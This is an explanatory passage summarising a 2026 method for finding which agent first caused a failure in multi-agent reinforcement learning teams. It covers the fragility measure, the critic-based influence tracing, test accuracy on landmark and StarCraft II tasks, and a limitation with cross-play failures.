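Explaining a team's failure also requires finding out which agent went wrong first. The first agent seen behaving strangely may only be reacting to another. If a faulty sensor makes one robot drift slightly off course and its teammate swerves wildly to avoid it, a monitor would probably notice the teammate first.

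Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, propose a method with two stages. The first looks for agents in a fragile state, where a tiny change in what they observe could greatly change what they do. For agent $i$ with observation $o_i$, let $J_i(o_i)$ be the negative logarithm of the probability of its currently preferred action. The method changes the observation by a small amount $\eta_i$ and calculates

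$$L_i = J_i(o_i + \eta_i) - J_i(o_i) - \nabla J_i(o_i)^{\top}\eta_i.$$

$L_i$ is the difference between the actual value of $J_i$ and the value predicted by a straight line. If the line predicts 0.12 and the actual value is 0.50, $L_i$ is 0.38. The first agent whose $L_i$ goes well outside its normal range becomes the suspect.

The second stage checks whether a teammate caused the suspect's instability. It uses a critic, a network that estimates an agent's future reward from the situation and all agents' actions. The method uses the critic's derivatives to calculate how strongly each teammate's action affects the suspect and whether small deviations by that teammate would grow or fade. It then moves to the teammate with the strongest growing influence and repeats the step until it finds no further source. Finally, it charts how the failure spread, with the strength and timing of each link.

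Shefin and colleagues tested this on jointly trained teams by disturbing one agent and checking whether the method identified it. They used 500 episodes of a task in which three or five agents spread out over landmarks, and 100 episodes of StarCraft II. The method identified the disturbed agent in 88.2% to 99.4% of cases, depending on the setup. Disturbing agents in states the method had marked as influential also caused longer-lasting instability, which is some evidence that the links are real.

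The method assumes that every failure starts with a single agent, so it would be misleading for failures like those in cross-play, where two agents follow incompatible conventions and neither is the source.
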